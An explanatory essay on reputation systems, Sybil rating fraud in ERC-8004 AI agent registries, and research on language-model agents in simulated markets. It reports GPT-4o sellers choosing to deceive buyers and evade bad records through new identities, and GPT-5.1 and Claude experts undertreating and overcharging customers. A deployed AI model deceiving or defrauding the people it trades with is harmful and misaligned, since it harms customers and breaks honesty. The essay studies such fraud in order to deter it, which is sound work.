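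Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than one that requires dues from newcomers. The discount on Swanson's new accounts looks like such dues. Swanson gave excellent service through those accounts, and each collected up to 17 positive ratings, but the amount buyers would pay did not detectably increase.

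An entry fee is an alternative to dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat will keep out poorer honest people. A marketplace could instead demand a deposit that misbehaving members forfeit, but someone would need the authority to judge them. Friedman and Resnick preferred to let each person have one permanent pseudonym per marketplace, and described a way to issue it without revealing who owns it. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. She can then show the signed letter to anyone, and not even the intermediary knows which pseudonym is hers. Encryption software can do the same electronically if the intermediary can reliably tell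 real people apart.

### Ratings from invented customers

Sellers who can easily register new names can use them to escape bad ratings and to fake good ones. eBay made faking good ratings somewhat harder by accepting ratings only from people who had completed an auction together. ERC-8004, a newer standard for public registries of AI agents and their ratings, has no such requirement. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. ERC-8004 went live in January 2026, and by mid-May more than 170,000 agents had registered.

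*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every rating on the three blockchains with the most activity. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it recognises owners only by account, so an owner can open another account and rate from there. Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the service. A fake rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. A hundred ratings from invented customers on Base cost about 27 cents, whether they promote the seller's own agent or damage a rival's record.

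Most of the reviewers appear to have been fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of them on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as parts of coordinated Sybil attacks. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on those chains, respectively, had no valid ratings left. The flags are based on patterns of behaviour, so some may be wrong, but customers could not rely on the registry to decide whom to trust. The study doesn't measure how much money anyone lost, but it may not have been much, since only 3% to 15% of the registered agents had a valid file listing a service that a customer could call.

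Tying ratings to payments gives limited protection, because a dishonest provider can pay itself through a false customer and get the money back. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which rates a provider separately for each buyer according to how strongly past payments connect it to providers the buyer already uses. One of its methods treats payments as pipes and calculates how much could flow from the buyer's existing network to the new provider. Even a thousand false customers paying one another add nothing to this flow unless they are connected to the real network. To create that connection, the dishonest provider has to spend money with real providers.

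The researchers tested this with simulated attackers on records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. For the 813 buyers tested, manipulating the ratings cost attackers the equivalent of 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that recommends whatever similar customers bought. One drawback, which the dues-paying model would predict, is that an honest newcomer who has received no payments from the buyer's network looks much like a cheat.

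### A market with AI agents on both sides

The eBay studies could show bad ratings but not what sellers intended. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) could question their sellers directly, because the buyers and sellers in their simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, were language-model agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

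The marketplace fixed prices at 8 for goods advertised as high quality and 3 for goods advertised as low quality. High-quality goods cost 4 to make and were worth 12 to a buyer, while low-quality goods cost 2 and were worth 4. An honest sale of a high-quality item earned the seller and the buyer 4 each, and an honest sale of a low-quality item earned them only 1 each. A seller who advertised high quality and delivered low earned 6, and the buyer lost 4.

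The researchers instructed the sellers to maximise profit but did not tell them to cheat. In every round, the researchers also asked each seller one question about each of five known weaknesses of rating systems. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest one, and the sellers kept no memory of the interview.

| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Answers choosing to exploit it |
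|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheats in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drops a bad record and returns under a new identity | 63% |
| Opening period | Cheats before buyers have any ratings to consult | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Builds a record cheaply in order to exploit it later | 23% |
| Rating delay | Cheats while recent bad ratings are not yet visible | 16% |

The order makes sense for a profit-seeking seller, since cheating is safest when there are no future sales to lose. But the wording of the questions affected the answers. In the exit question, the seller had to imagine that the market was about to close and delete its reputation. The re-entry question told every seller that it had already collected many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not it had. The value imbalance question asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market could not do. The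 percentages therefore show what GPT-4o would agree to in a described situation, not what it planned to do.

The sellers restarted under a new identity about 11 times per run, and their written reasoning involved deception more often in rounds eight to ten. Fraudulent goods made up 26% of listings in one set of runs and 13% of sales in another.

Both figures are surprisingly low. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating never cost a seller a sale. With a budget of 18 per round, a seller could make four high-quality items and earn 16, or make nine low-quality ones, advertise them all as high quality and earn 54. A seller who understood this would have cheated in every round. Lei and colleagues point out that anything less than constant cheating therefore reflects how GPT-4o behaves rather than the incentives. The sellers may have believed their instructions,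 which mentioned that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment shows little about how well ratings restrain a seller who could lose sales over a bad rating.

Buyers had good reason to keep buying. They gained 4 from an honest high-quality sale and lost 4 from a false one, so trusting the advertisements gave them an average gain whenever more than half of the high-quality claims were true. In the runs with 13% fraud, about 82% of those claims were true.

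### Putting money behind the claim

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a guarantee to any listing. A seller who guaranteed high quality staked 8, and a buyer who received something worse could pay 1 to challenge the claim. If the challenge succeeded, the seller forfeited the 8 to the buyer, which turned a cheating seller's profit of 6 into a loss of 2 and the buyer's loss of 4 into a gain of 3.

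If buyers challenge a false guarantee with probability *p*, deception earns 6 − 8*p* on average. It pays less than an honest high-quality sale when

6 − 8*p* < 4, or *p* > 1/4.

Deception becomes less profitable than honesty once buyers challenge more than one in four false guarantees. This threshold is the seller's saving from making the cheaper product (2) divided by the stake (8). With a stake of 4, it would be one in two, and with a stake of 2 or less, deception would always pay at least as well as honesty. A cheated buyer in this market gets back 8 for a fee of 1, and so has good reason to challenge every time.

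Unlike a rating, the stake deters a seller from cheating in the last round as well as the first, and the seller cannot escape it by taking a new identity. But guarantees were optional, so a cheat could omit one and keep the full 6 unless buyers refused to believe high-quality claims without a guarantee. If buyers do refuse, honest sellers can offer guarantees at no cost, because they get their stake back, and cheats cannot afford to copy them.

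In the simulation, the guarantee cut fraudulent sales from 46 per run to 14. Sellers' total profit rose by 32%, from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485. Most of the buyers' improvement came from 149 additional honest sales of high-quality products, which sellers had not made in the market with ratings alone. These sales were worth about 594 to buyers, while the 32 avoided frauds were worth about 127.

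The totals also suggest that buyers rarely collected a stake. The 14 remaining frauds earned their sellers the full 6 each, 84 in total, and cost buyers the full 4 each. Either these sellers didn't offer the guarantee, or the buyers didn't challenge, or the reported totals leave out the penalties. The guarantee seems to have worked mainly by changing what sellers chose to make.

Finally, the researchers posted three messages about financial pressure in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. One message announced higher platform fees, another described a loan payment the seller could not cover, and the third described a price war in which competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%.

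| Condition | Frauds per run, ratings only | Frauds per run, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The guarantee made almost no difference to fraud in the price war, although profits and buyers' gains were still somewhat higher with it. Lei and colleagues attribute the weak effect on fraud to lower margins, which reduce the reward for honesty. But prices in the simulation were fixed, so margins never shrank. The sellers were reacting to a description of a price war, and a real one might weaken the guarantee more or less.

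The first column is more puzzling, because fraud under pressure was at most about a fifth of what it was without pressure, when one would expect pressure to increase it. Sellers could communicate in the runs with pressure and apparently could not in the runs without it, although one passage in the paper's appendix contradicts this. Communication may have made sellers more honest, or the market may vary too much for five runs per condition to give a reliable rate. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may well cheat more skilfully or refuse more often. These uncertainties affect the measured rates but not the arithmetic of the stake.

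### One cheat with nine names

Each seller in TruthMarketTwin acted for itself, but in a simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), one dishonest operator could control several sellers. Twelve language-model sellers offered cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 steps, and the operator ran none, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000, but it advertised them as better than they were, using a different writing style for each identity.

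At each step, buyers could see up to five randomly chosen listings with their sellers' ratings, and could bid on one car or pass. After a purchase, they voted on whether the description had been accurate. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the rating of one of the cheat's identities fell below 0.3, the operator retired that identity and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8.

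Extra identities brought the cheat surprisingly little revenue. When it controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of the market's revenue, whichever of three recent models played the buyers. When it controlled nine, it took only 10% to 17%. The ratings helped to expose it, since honest sellers stayed close to a perfect score while the cheat's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers still did not use this difference consistently, which is why the cheat made any sales.

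Trade fell much more. Buyers made about 10 bids per step when the cheat had three identities and about 6 when it had nine. If the cheat's share of bids was similar to its share of revenue, it received at most one of those 6 bids, so at least four sales were lost for every car it sold, compared with the market where it had three identities. Akerlof also argued that cheats drive out honest business, but here the buyers withdrew and the honest sellers stayed.

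Some of the lost trade came from a shortage of honest listings as well as from suspicion. The simulation always had twelve sellers, so giving the cheat six more identities meant removing six honest sellers. If every seller offers one car, a buyer who looks at five listings finds an average of 3.75 honest ones when nine sellers are honest, but only 1.25 when three are. With three honest sellers, all five listings are fraudulent about one time in six, and the buyer is right not to buy. A cheat in a real marketplace could create a similar shortage by posting so many listings that buyers rarely see the honest ones, though the honest sellers would still be in the market.

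Making buyers more careful reduced the damage but did not end it. Karten and colleagues gave some buyers the usual price range for each grade of car, warned them that sellers might lie, and had them compare each description with the rating and with their own past purchases. Against six false sellers, this cut the cheat's share of revenue by about 30% and left the number of bids roughly unchanged. Buyers had been losing heavily on average and now came close to breaking even. The team also trained a small model for this market, which raised the share of the cheat's listings it recognised from 88% to 92%. Each setting in the main experiment ran only three times, so small differences between models mean little, but the fall in trade appeared with all three models used as buyers.

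## Overload of the best-rated providers

Ratings can fail even when providers do their best and customers report truthfully, because a good record can attract more work than a provider can handle.

Suppose one translator delivers nine good translations in ten and another delivers seven. Anyone who needs a translation should choose the first. If a hundred people do so in the same week, most of them will wait too long and complain, while the second translator has nothing to do. Nobody has cheated, but people have missed exchanges with the second translator that would have benefited both sides.

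Most models of trust between agents exclude overload by assuming that a provider can serve any number of requests at once with no loss of quality, as Yu and colleagues point out in their 2013 survey. That assumption is reasonable for a video on a website, but not for a person packing parcels.

The survey treats the problem as a congestion game, in which the value of a choice depends on how many others make the same one, as when commuters choose between bus routes. Sending *x* requests to one provider has a total cost of

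*x* · *d*(*x*) / *r*,

where *d*(*x*) is the delay at that load and *r* is the provider's rating. For example, say that ten requests take one step to serve and twenty take two. Sending all twenty to a provider rated 0.9 costs 20 × 2/0.9, or about 44. Sending half of them to a provider rated only 0.6 brings the total down to about 28.

### A good record that destroys itself

Yu and colleagues simulated a market with 1,000 dependents and 200 providers. Half the providers gave correct results 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and these rates never changed. Each dependent needed one service per step for 500 steps. 85% of the time it chose the provider it rated highest, and otherwise it picked one at random to look for a better one. Each provider could serve ten requests per step, and every request had a deadline of three steps.

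The 100 reliable providers could therefore serve exactly 1,000 requests per step, as many as the dependents made. The dependents sent about 75 of these requests to the unreliable half through random choices, which left the reliable providers with a little spare capacity. But the reliable providers could meet their deadlines only if the dependents spread the other 925 requests almost evenly among them, and the dependents had no way to coordinate.

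The rating formula was

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2),

which gives an untried provider 0.5. A late result counted as a failure even if it was correct. A provider that gets nine jobs right out of ten has a rating of 10/12, or 0.83. If four of the nine were late, it has five successes and five failures, and its rating is 0.5, the same as if nobody had ever tried it.

A reliable provider began with few customers, most of whom had found it by chance. It served them well, so its rating rose and more dependents chose it, until requests arrived faster than it could serve them. For example, 40 dependents might settle on one provider that handles requests in order. It will finish 30 of the first 40 requests on time, but 30 are still waiting when the next 40 arrive, so all the new ones will be late. From the fourth step on, every result counts as a failure even though the provider is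 working at full capacity. Its rating falls and dependents move on to crowd another provider, while the first can start to rebuild its record.

These cycles continued throughout the run. The ratings of reliable providers averaged 0.53, although their true reliability was 0.9. In a second version, providers regularly cleared expired requests from their queues and immediately told the dependents. The average rating then fell to 0.43.

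Yu and colleagues explain that dependents who learn of a failure sooner also complain sooner, which shortens the cycle. The example of the 40 dependents suggests why the average also falls. If they all kept sending requests for ten steps, a provider that never cleared its queue would finish 100 requests, 70 of them late. Another 300 would still be waiting and would not yet have affected its rating. A provider that cleared its queue would finish 100 requests on time and reject 220, and each rejection would count as a failure. This second provider would serve over three times as many requests on time, but would also get about three times as many bad ratings. The formula starts at 0.5 and moves further from it as evidence accumulates, so a typical dependent would rate the first provider about 0.37 and the second about 0.33.

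Comparing these averages with 0.9 somewhat overstates the damage. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2015) repeats the experiment and defines a provider's reputation as the average rating among all dependents who have used it. Each dependent made only about 75 random choices among 200 providers, so many of those ratings probably rested on one or two results. After a single result, the formula gives 2/3 for a success and 1/3 for a failure, so even a 90% reliable provider that was never late would average only 0.63. Having few results pulls the average toward 0.5 but not below it, so an average of 0.43 shows that many dependents received more failures than successes from providers that were 90% reliable.

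The survey concludes that such ratings become less useful for choosing a provider. The simulation did not test whether bad providers benefit, but they could. A provider that is 60% reliable and has no queue would eventually earn a rating of about 0.6, higher than the 0.53 of the reliable but overloaded providers. Dependents also can't tell from a low rating whether a provider is dishonest or merely busy, which gives cheats an excuse. And a provider that expects mediocre ratings no matter how well it works has less to lose by cheating.

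### Spreading the requests

Dependents overload the best-rated provider partly out of self-interest and partly because its rating describes past work, not its current queue. Suppose 20 dependents, each with one request, choose between a provider that is 90% reliable and one that is 80% reliable, and each provider can serve ten requests on time. If everyone chooses the better provider, they get nine good results on average. If they could see both queues, 11 would choose the better provider and nine the other, because nobody could then improve their chances by switching. That gives an average of 16.2 good results, close to the 17 from an even split, so most of the loss in this example comes from not seeing the queues.

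Global Considerations, an early proposal described in the survey, takes providers' current load into account. If a provider receives twice as many requests as it can handle, the method halves its chance of being chosen in the next round.

A central broker can go further and assign the requests itself. Yu, Shen and colleagues, in *A Reputation-aware Decision-making Approach for Improving the Efficiency of Crowdsourcing Systems*, propose one called SWORD. If a good result is worth 1, it gives each provider the score

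*V*(*r* − *c*) + target − queue,

where *r* is the rating, *c* the cost of a request, and the target a queue length that depends mainly on how fast the provider works. The broker fills the queue of the highest-scoring provider up to its target, then moves on to the next, skipping any whose rating is below the minimum the customer has set. A larger *V* gives ratings more weight. At the value of 2 that Yu used in tests, a provider rated 0.9 ranks ahead of an equally fast one rated 0.7 only if it has no more requests waiting.

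Yu tested the broker in a simulation of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The broker produced the most value, measured as correct, on-time results minus the cost of the requests. The second-best method ignored ratings and let workers take tasks first-come, first-served. It beat all three methods that steered tasks to well-rated workers. Those methods got more accurate work but completed far fewer tasks because they gave too many to the same people. The simulation put them at a disadvantage, since its most reliable workers could finish only five tasks per step, while its least reliable could finish 20.

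The broker's gains came with slightly less accurate work on average. The survey adds that a central broker is hard to scale and that dependents cannot see how it makes decisions. The broker also needs to know every provider's capacity and queue, and an open system may have no party that everyone would trust to act as one.

Providers can instead protect themselves by choosing which requests to accept. In *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, Yu, Miao and colleagues present DRAFT, a method that helps each provider make this choice. They report that it used the providers' combined capacity almost as efficiently as possible. A dependent that is refused immediately still has time to go elsewhere, unlike one that is rejected after its deadline. However, the provider's rating is safe only if dependents don't count a refusal as a failure.

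Yu, Miao and colleagues (2014) later compared six methods in *Reputation-aware Task Allocation for Human Trustees*. They found that DRAFT did well when demand exceeded capacity but came last when demand was low, because it turned away work that providers had time to do. Always choosing the most trusted provider gave the best quality at low demand, but the share of tasks done satisfactorily with this method fell by as much as 45 percentage points as demand rose.

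Their new method did about 10% better than DRAFT when demand exceeded capacity, and it accepted every request when demand was lower. A provider with *q* requests waiting accepts up to

*E*/*q* − 1/(*rR*)

new ones, rounded down, where *E* is its eagerness to work, *r* its rating and *R* the payment for a good result. With *E* at 40, *r* at 0.9 and *R* at 1, it accepts six new requests when five are waiting, two when ten are waiting and none when 20 are. It never accepts more than it can process in one step.

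Providers would have good reason to adopt this rule. In a market where equally reliable providers followed four different rules, the worst-off provider using this rule still scored 48% higher on well-being, on average, than the best-off provider that accepted every request. Each additional payment adds less to the well-being score than the one before.

The same paper reports on an eight-week software course at Beihang University in which 122 students worked in teams. About half of them divided tasks according to past performance. In that group, students with high ratings received about 56% more tasks on average than those with medium ratings, though the load varied widely among highly rated students. This imbalance was much milder than in the simulations, where dependents sent nearly everything to their favourite provider. The students divided the work in weekly meetings, so they could probably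 see when a teammate had too much to do, which strangers in a marketplace usually cannot.

*Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which busy providers pass requests to others they trust and raise their prices as their queues grow. Dependents can see from a higher price, but not from a rating, that they should wait or try someone else. In a simulated network of 10,476 workers, based on who trusted whom on the review site Epinions, fewer tasks missed their deadlines than under four other methods, including DRAFT, but the quality of the work was slightly lower. Workers earned at least 14.9% more on average than under DRAFT.

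The 2016 paper also warns that crowding can lead to cascading failures. In the survey's example of how lateness could spread, a manufacturer that receives a component too late misses its own deadline with the next customer. The simulations did not measure such a cascade. They also come from one group of researchers testing their own remedies, so the rankings are less certain than the basic problem, which follows from limited capacity and ratings that don't account for the queue.

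### Whether crowding is exploitation

Dependents who overload a good provider are not exploiting it in the sense used here, because each makes an ordinary request that the provider could refuse, and none gains from the overload. The bad ratings they give for late work may be unfair to the provider, but the work was late.

Overload creates openings for exploitation. A shop exploits its customers if it takes payment in advance and keeps accepting orders it knows it cannot fill on time, because the customers cannot see the backlog. A rival could also overload a provider by placing orders under many names, so that genuine customers wait too long and complain.

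It is harder to say whether an overworked provider is being exploited. The 2014 paper by Yu and colleagues cites reports that sellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao were chronically overworked and that some had died of exhaustion. It takes these reports as a sign that methods for allocating work ignore human limits, but does not show that ratings caused the overwork. A buyer who doesn't know how many others have ordered is hardly taking advantage of the seller. The marketplace operator bears more responsibility if it can see the orders piling up and earns money from each one, especially if sellers drop in its rankings when they turn work away.

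## Fraud by experts in markets of language-model agents

Ratings and guarantees work only if customers can judge the service they received. A driver with squealing brakes often can't judge the repair. The car may need only new brake pads, or it may need new pads and discs, which cost far more, and only the mechanic who takes the wheel off knows which. If the driver pays for both and the squeal stops, the driver can never find out whether pads alone would have stopped it. This makes the repair a credence good. Many medical treatments and legal services are also credence goods, as is a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city.

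*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways for an expert, such as a car mechanic, to cheat. In undertreatment, the mechanic does too little, for example by fitting only new brake pads when the discs are worn out too. In overtreatment, the mechanic also replaces good discs. In overcharging, the mechanic fits only pads but bills for discs too. Drivers notice undertreatment because the brakes still squeal after the repair they paid for. They can't tell overtreatment or overcharging from an honest major repair, because in each case the squeal is gone and the bill is high.

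Such fraud seems to be common. Dulleck and colleagues cite an estimate from a US government survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

### Four experts and four customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub simulate a market for credence goods in which four experts compete for four customers. All eight are agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

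Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds. A minor treatment costs 2 and solves only small problems. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11, and can diagnose any customer perfectly at no cost. A customer who picks an expert has to accept the treatment and the bill that the expert chooses. The customer gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and pays the bill either way. Customers who stay out of the market get 1.6, and experts without customers get nothing.

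If no rule constrains the experts, the most profitable plan is to give everyone the minor treatment and charge the major price, *p*. This solves the customer's problem only if it is small, so the customer can expect

½(10 − *p*) + ½(0 − *p*) = 5 − *p*.

The customer gains 2 on average at a price of 3, which is better than staying out, but loses 3 on average at a price of 8. Customers who expect fraud should therefore enter only if some expert charges 3 or less for the major treatment. An expert who cheats still earns 1 per customer at a price of 3, so theory predicts that competition will push the price down to that level and everyone will trade, but no expert will solve a big problem.

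A market like that survives but loses half the value it could create. Honest treatment creates a value of 8 for a small problem and 4 for a big one, an average of 6 per customer or 24 for all four. Under fraud, a big problem costs the expert 2 and gives the customer nothing, so the average falls to 3 and the total to 12. Honest experts can't match a price of 3 because the major treatment costs them 6, so they lose out like the honest sellers in Akerlof's market.

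### A single meeting

Erlei and Meub first ran 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of four instructions to the experts and three sets of market rules. Each expert decided in advance how it would treat and bill every customer, so the researchers could see its plans even if no customers came. The following results are from the markets where no rules constrained the experts.

| Experts' instructions | Average price, minor / major | What the experts planned | Customers who entered |
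|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 5 / 7 | Minor treatment at the major price, always | None |
| No goal stated | 5 / 8 | Minor treatment at the major price, always | None |
| Care only about fairness | 4 / 8 | Mostly honest, with some overtreatment | None |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 2 / 6 | Almost always honest | Almost all |

Customers were right to avoid the first two groups of experts, who would have cost them an average of 2 or 3 each. Nobody lost money to fraud in these markets, but trade had broken down, and the agents earned a total of only 6.4 out of a possible 24.

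The fair-minded experts lost their business even though honest treatment at their prices would have given a customer 6 for a small problem and 2 for a big one, an average of 4. Customers could not see the experts' instructions, and these prices looked much like those of the experts who planned to cheat.

Only experts who cared about the joint payoff attracted customers, and they did so by charging no more than the treatments cost. Erlei and Meub report that these experts lost money. Even at those prices, an expert who cheated would have cost customers 1 on average, so customers seem to have entered the market because prices were low, without considering what an expert could gain by lying.

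### Sixteen rounds

The researchers then let the same eight agents play 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination of conditions. Every agent kept a record of its own past prices, choices and payoffs. Experts who attracted no customers began to cut their prices. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, almost no customers entered at the start, but most were entering by the fourth round.

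But fraud continued. These experts planned the minor treatment for nearly every big problem and charged the major price. Customers who entered paid about 4 on average, which leaves an expected payoff of about 1 when the expert cheats. They returned before prices were low enough to make up for the fraud.

In half of these markets, each expert kept the same label throughout, so customers could recognise an expert who had treated them badly. In the other half, the researchers shuffled the labels every round. The table shows the four customers' total income over the 16 rounds. If all four had stayed out, their total would have been 102.

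| Experts' instructions | Could customers recognise experts? | Average price paid | Reported income | Expected income if half the problems were big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | No | 3.95 | 160 | 79 |
| Maximise own payoff | Yes | 4.11 | 55 | 67 |
| No goal stated | No | 4.66 | 103 | 41 |
| No goal stated | Yes | 4.63 | 184 | 71 |

According to the reported incomes, being able to recognise experts badly hurt customers when the experts were self-interested. These customers ended up with barely half of what they would have had by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised customers' income by almost 80%. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effect of reputation depends on the experts' instructions.

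Much of this contrast probably comes from luck. If half the problems are big and experts solve none of them, all eight agents together can earn at most 12 a round on average. The agents in the first row of the table reportedly earned about 15, so either fewer than the intended half of the problems were big or the figures contain an error. The reported prices and payoffs imply that about 69% of the customers who traded in the first row had small problems, compared with about 48% in the second.

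The last column of the table removes this difference by combining the reported prices, participation and undertreatment rates with an even split of big and small problems. Recognising experts then has a much smaller effect, slightly harmful in one case and somewhat helpful in the other. More importantly, all four figures fall below 102, so although customers came back to these markets, on average they would have done better to stay away.

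Labels did have some effect on experts with no stated goal, who undertreated 87% of the big problems they took on when customers could recognise individual experts and nearly 100% when they could not. But customers had little use for what they learned, because all four experts ran on the same model with the same instructions, and a customer who left one cheat was likely to find another. The only effective punishment was to leave the market, which customers rarely did once prices had dropped. Everyone also knew that round 16 would be the last, which in theory removes the reason to protect a reputation.

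Language models may also be less affected than people by whether they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people in a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, but most of the models did not show this drop.

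### Making experts liable

A liability rule obliges experts to solve the customer's problem, which rules out undertreatment but still allows overtreatment and overcharging. In the one-round markets, the rule was enough to bring in every customer, whatever instructions the experts were given.

Most of the gain went to the experts. Experts with self-interested instructions or no stated goal charged 8 for both treatments, so a customer ended up with 2, only 0.4 more than by staying out of the market. The expert earned 4 on average. In theory, competition should bring the price down to 5, leaving the customer with 5 and the expert with 1.

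Liability is also hard to enforce. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court must be able to establish the outcome, and ask how a patient could prove that a pain is still there. The result may depend on what the customer does after the treatment. In an open system, the expert is also harder to find, and may have left or taken a new name.

### Proving which treatment the expert gave

A weaker rule, verifiability, prevents overcharging by requiring experts to charge for the treatment they actually gave, as when a mechanic has to leave the replaced parts in the customer's boot. In theory it can also prevent undertreatment, because customers can work out from the prices which treatment an expert would rather give. Suppose the minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major one costs 6. An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and gains nothing by lying. An expert who charges 4 and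 7 earns 2 on the minor treatment but only 1 on the major one, and so has a reason to undertreat.

GPT-5.1 did not follow this logic as either expert or customer. In the one-round version, self-interested experts posted average prices of 5 and 9, with a margin of 3 on both treatments, and no customers came. Experts with no stated goal posted average prices of 4 and 7, and every customer came. Both groups of experts planned widespread undertreatment. Customers were right to distrust the first group, but those who went to the second could expect a payoff of only 1.

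Under verifiability, self-interested experts and those with no stated goal still undertreated at least 97% of the big problems they took on over 16 rounds. However, customers paid less, between 2.7 and 2.9 on average, because experts could no longer bill a minor treatment as a major one. If big and small problems had been equally common, the four customers would have earned between 137 and 152 in total over the game at those prices, compared with 102 for staying out. Erlei and Meub are less positive about verifiability because total income was often lower than in the unregulated market, but the uneven mix of problems distorts that comparison as well.

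### Changing the experts' instructions

Changing the experts' instructions reduced fraud far more. The fairness prompt read, "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B was the customer. Over 16 rounds without market rules, experts with this prompt undertreated fewer than 5% of big problems but overtreated about a quarter of small ones. Experts who maximised the joint payoff undertreated between 3% and 6% of big problems. Customers almost always entered the market in both cases.

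The difficulty is that whoever owns the expert writes the instructions. In markets without rules, experts with no stated goal earned a little over 2 per round. Fair-minded experts earned between nothing and 0.9, and those who maximised the joint payoff lost about 1. An owner who wants to make money would choose neither of the honest prompts. (Telling experts to maximise their own payoff was not the most profitable choice either, because those experts cut their prices further and earned only 1.3 to 1.6.)

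Verifiability changed the ranking, with fair-minded experts earning 0.9 to 1.2 per round and the two groups that cheated earning 0.5 to 0.9. But all four experts in a market always had the same instructions, so the simulations do not show whether one fair expert could win customers from three cheats.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested this kind of competition with human customers. Human experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or leave both to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in some versions they could choose the model's goal. In markets without rules, 66% of customers went to an expert when the goals were hidden, and 80% did when the goals were visible. The share choosing a self-interested AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one that maximised the joint payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The market's income rose from 52%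 to 74% of its maximum.

Showing customers the experts' goals gave honest experts the customers that GPT-5.1's fair-minded experts could not attract. This worked because the researcher guaranteed that the displayed goal was the real one. In an open system, someone would have to check this, and experts have a reason to resist because, without other rules, they earned the most when every AI expert was self-interested and customers could not see that.

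### How people behave in the same market

Erlei and Meub took their market from an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which 936 students played for real money. Both experiments lasted 16 rounds and used the same treatment costs and value for a solved problem. The closest comparison is between the versions in which experts competed on price and faced no rules.

| Who played | Could customers recognise experts? | Customers who entered | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid |
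|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 73% | 73% | 5.35 |
| People | Yes | 85% | 64% | 5.80 |
| GPT-5.1, no goal stated | No | 77% | Nearly 100% | 4.66 |
| GPT-5.1, no goal stated | Yes | 88% | 87% | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | No | 67% | 100% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | Yes | 78% | 100% | 4.11 |

Human experts cheated less often but charged more, and their customers did badly too. They earned 1.21 per round when they could not recognise experts and 0.94 when they could, so these people would also have been better off staying out. (The calculation behind the last column of the income table gives 1.16 and 1.09 for the human markets. That is fairly close to the real figures, which supports using it for the AI markets.)

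In the version where customers could not choose their expert and no rule protected them, 27% of human experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. GPT-5.1's behaviour depended much more on its instructions, and its rate of undertreatment was close to either 0% or 100% in most conditions.

Human customers also reacted to bad treatment. In the versions without competition or liability, 57% of those whose expert had solved their problem traded again in the next round, compared with 32% of those whose expert had undertreated them. Human customers were also spread more evenly among experts. A human expert with any customers had about 1.5 on average, while a GPT-5.1 expert that cheated had about three. Most AI customers apparently went to whichever expert was cheapest.

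Liability worked well for people. When experts were liable and competed on price, 99% of customers entered and earned 4.56 per round, close to the 5 that theory predicts. The human experts charged 5.42 on average, far less than the 8 that GPT-5.1 charged, although GPT-5.1 had only one round to learn.

Verifiability did not help people who could not choose between experts. When experts competed, it reduced undertreatment from 73% to 53%. Few human experts set prices that removed their incentive to cheat. Without competition, the most common prices were 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. These prices give the expert a margin of 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, though they look fair because they would divide the gains equally if the expert were honest.

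Experts' incomes are harder to compare because human experts received 1.6 in any round without customers, while AI experts received nothing. This payment may also have put human experts under less pressure to cut prices.

People did much better than AI agents in one-round markets. Erlei found that 66% of human customers approached a human expert even when no rule protected them, and only 15% to 20% of the experts overcharged. Customers approached AI experts only 44% to 50% of the time. Groups of four human customers, playing for real money, earned 7.4 with human experts but only 3.6 with Claude, which was instructed to maximise the expert's payoff and whose fraud cost them money. They would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market.

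### Other models, prompts and kinds of reputation

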